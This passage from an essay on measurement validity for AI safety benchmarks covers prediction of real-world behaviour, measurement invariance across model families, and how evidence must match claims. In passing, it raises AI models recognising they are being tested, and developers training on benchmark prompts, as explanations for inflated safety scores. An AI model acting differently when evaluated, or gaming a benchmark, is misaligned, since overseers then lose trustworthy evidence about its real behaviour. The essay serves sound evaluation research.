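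An intervention shows that a score can respond to a property, but researchers need other evidence to show that the property explains the existing differences in their sample. Heating a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but one house may have a higher reading than another because its thermometer hangs in the sun. Similarly, refusal training could raise every model's HarmBench score even if most of the differences among 134 released models came from something else.

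### Predicting behaviour outside the test

A developer who cites a safety benchmark is usually making a claim about how the AI model will behave with users. Researchers can test such a claim by measuring how strongly models' benchmark scores correlate with the same models' observed behaviour in use. A strong correlation would count against the idea that the scores reflect only the models' ability to recognise that they are being tested, because that ability would not make a model safer with users.

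Such tests need a trustworthy measure of safety in use, which often does not exist. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed tests of whether AI systems might escape human control. It used a validity framework that normally includes correlation with an accepted standard, but left out that part because no such standard existed for what the tests were meant to measure.

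Wang and colleagues therefore used other tests as substitutes for real harm. The strongest relation they found was the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, but the size of that correlation is very uncertain. They also point out that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that similar tests agree and does not show that AgentHarm predicts safety in general.

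Small samples make correlations between safety measures unreliable. Wang and colleagues mention a trade-off between measures whose correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When they drew random sets of seven models from their own list, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Evidence from actual use is less encouraging, though it mostly doesn't measure how strongly benchmark scores relate to real-world behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict this behaviour. It describes a medical study in which AI models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. High scores therefore do not guarantee safe responses, but they may still be informative, because models with lower scores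 might have done worse.

Researchers can also make test conditions more like actual use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran four safety benchmarks through scaffolds, which are programs that split up tasks, call an AI model several times and combine the results. With one simple scaffold, the failure rate was about 7 percentage points higher than when the model was asked directly, or one additional failure in every 14 cases. A developer who measured safety only through direct questions would have underestimated how often the complete system failed.

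An AI model's overall benchmark score may be a poor guide to harm, even if the model behaves exactly as it did in the test, because users' requests differ from the benchmark's prompts. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts concern fraud and half concern chemical weapons. Model A fails on 9% of the fraud prompts and 1% of the weapons prompts, while model B fails on 1% and 9%, so both fail on 5% overall. If a million user requests include 1,000 about fraud and 10 about chemical weapons, model A will give about 90 harmful responses and model B about 11. Yu and colleagues used real data on how common different requests are and found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk. Risk also depends on the severity of each failure, since one failure about weapons could do more damage than many about fraud.

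A score can predict behaviour well even if its name misdescribes what it measures. If larger models refused more harmful requests both in tests and in use, a "harmlessness" score that mostly reflected model size would still predict refusals. Such a score might be enough for a company choosing between models, but not for a developer who wanted to know what to change.

### Comparing model families and generations

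A benchmark might measure refusal in one family of AI models and something else in another. Measurement invariance means that AI models with the same level of the construct have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The *Standards* count evidence of invariance as evidence about internal structure, and fit statistics are useful for testing it. Researchers fit the same factor model to two groups, then require the groups to have equal loadings, and then equal expected scores at each level of the factor. If either requirement makes the fit much worse, the benchmark works differently in the two groups.

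With item response theory, researchers can look for items that behave differently across groups. Suppose a prompt has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 for general chat models but a difficulty of 1 for medical fine-tunes. A chat model with a position of 1 on the latent variable passes with probability 0.73, while an equally cautious medical model passes with probability 0.50. These statistics don't identify the cause of the difference. Sireci and Benítez describe an international student survey in which an item about enjoying "reading about science" behaved differently in Spain and the United States. Experts who compared the two versions found that the Spanish one asked about reading science books.

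AI researchers rarely have enough models to test properly whether a score means the same thing for different groups of models. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families, fewer than two per family on average. They did compare generations, analysing the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 released afterwards, and their main findings held in both groups. This is good evidence that the pattern of correlations was not peculiar to one generation, but it does not show that a refusal score of 80% means the same for an older model as for a newer one.

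Khan and Hadfield-Menell found some signs that a benchmark score may not mean the same thing for different kinds of models. The three models whose safety ranks changed most between conditions were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine, and one of the finance models moved across nine rank positions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also warn that judges may become less accurate as AI models give longer and more qualified refusals than those researchers used to check the judges.

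Some failures of invariance are impossible to detect from the responses. If every item is one unit harder for a particular family, then

σ(a(θ − (b + 1))) = σ(a((θ − 1) − b))

The left side describes a benchmark that is unfair to the family, and the right side describes a family that is less safe by one unit. Both give the same probability for every response, so they fit the data equally well. To choose between them, researchers need outside information, such as human ratings of the responses or at least a few items they have good reason to consider fair.

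### Consequences of using the scores

The last source of evidence in the *Standards* is the consequences of using a test. Many theorists, including those who hold the causal definition, think these consequences have nothing to do with what a test measures. Sireci and Benítez reply that decisions based on scores affect people, so researchers have to justify the decisions too.

For safety benchmarks, these consequences are often unclear. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. One interviewee saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, except that it lets a company say its product is fine. Interviewees from industry said their companies needed safety evaluations for important decisions, but the evaluations they described for that purpose did not include published benchmarks.

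The consequences attached to a score can also change what it measures. If a regulator or customer rewards a high HarmBench score, developers have a reason to train on similar prompts, and the score may come to measure that training. Researchers could check by writing new prompts of the same kind and testing whether the models do much worse on them. A large drop would suggest that the published prompts no longer represent harmful requests in general.

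### Matching evidence to the claim

Few researchers could collect all this evidence for every benchmark, and many claims don't need it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the evidence required depends on how far a claim goes beyond what researchers measured. An AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably solve linear algebra problems from a textbook. Solving Olympiad problems is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert.

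Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. If it concerns a criterion, they ask whether researchers measured that criterion or something else that might predict it. Applied to the earlier example of a model that refuses 92% of a benchmark's harmful requests, their framework leads to roughly these requirements:

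| Claim about the AI model | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It refused 92% of these prompts, according to this scorer | The prompts, scorer and settings |
| It would refuse about as many new prompts of the same kinds | Good coverage, and similar results with other wordings and formats |
| It will refuse most harmful requests from users | A strong relation between benchmark scores and refusals in use |
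| It has a general disposition to refuse harmful requests | Agreement between methods, separation from other properties, and tests of the theory behind the disposition |

A benchmark that fails to support the last claim in the table may still support the first two, so researchers don't have to discard it. But developers often announce a claim near the bottom of the table when their evidence supports one near the top. A factor analysis does not supply all the missing evidence, because it is relevant only to the last row and provides only part of what that row requires.

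### Why different kinds of evidence narrow the possibilities

Someone could object that none of these methods proves what a benchmark measures. Different scorers can share a bias, training can change several properties at once, and a score can predict behaviour for the wrong reason. If fit is inadequate because it does not rule out rival explanations, the other kinds of evidence seem inadequate too.

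Different kinds of evidence rule out different explanations. For example, a factor that someone has named "refusal" could reflect a disposition to refuse, a peculiarity of the scorer, model size, or models recognizing that they are being tested. The table gives invented probabilities of four results under each explanation.

| Result | Disposition | Scorer | Size | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
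| The factor model fits well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A different kind of scorer gives similar rankings | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Refusal training raises the score of a copy of the same size | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Scores predict refusals in use, as judged by the original scorer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the four explanations start out equally likely, each has a probability of 25%, and good fit does not change that. Reporting more fit indices would not help, because they all summarise the same covariances.

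The other three results each count against a different rival explanation. If researchers observe all three, the probability of a disposition to refuse rises to 57%, and each rival falls to 14%. If they instead ran only the test with a different scorer, three times, the scorer explanation would have almost no probability left, but the other three explanations, including a disposition to refuse, would each have about 33%. Three different weak tests can therefore support a claim about what a benchmark measures better than many repetitions of one test.

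This calculation assumes that the results are independent once we know which explanation is true. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that the forms of validity are not independent. Studies can also share flaws. If researchers used the same 13 AI models for every test, one unusual model family could produce all the results. They would learn more by using other models, scorers and, ideally, research teams.

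The calculation also includes only rival explanations that someone has thought of. Thomson's bonds could pass all three tests, so researchers would still need the narrow-training experiment described earlier to distinguish the bonds from a single disposition.

Decision-makers don't always have to wait for that experiment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that when several credible possibilities remain, an assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. A company might reasonably use an AI model only for routine customer questions whether the model's refusals come from one disposition or from many separate learned reactions. The difference matters if the model will face unfamiliar requests with serious consequences, because a model that relies on separate reactions may not have learned one that fits the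 request.
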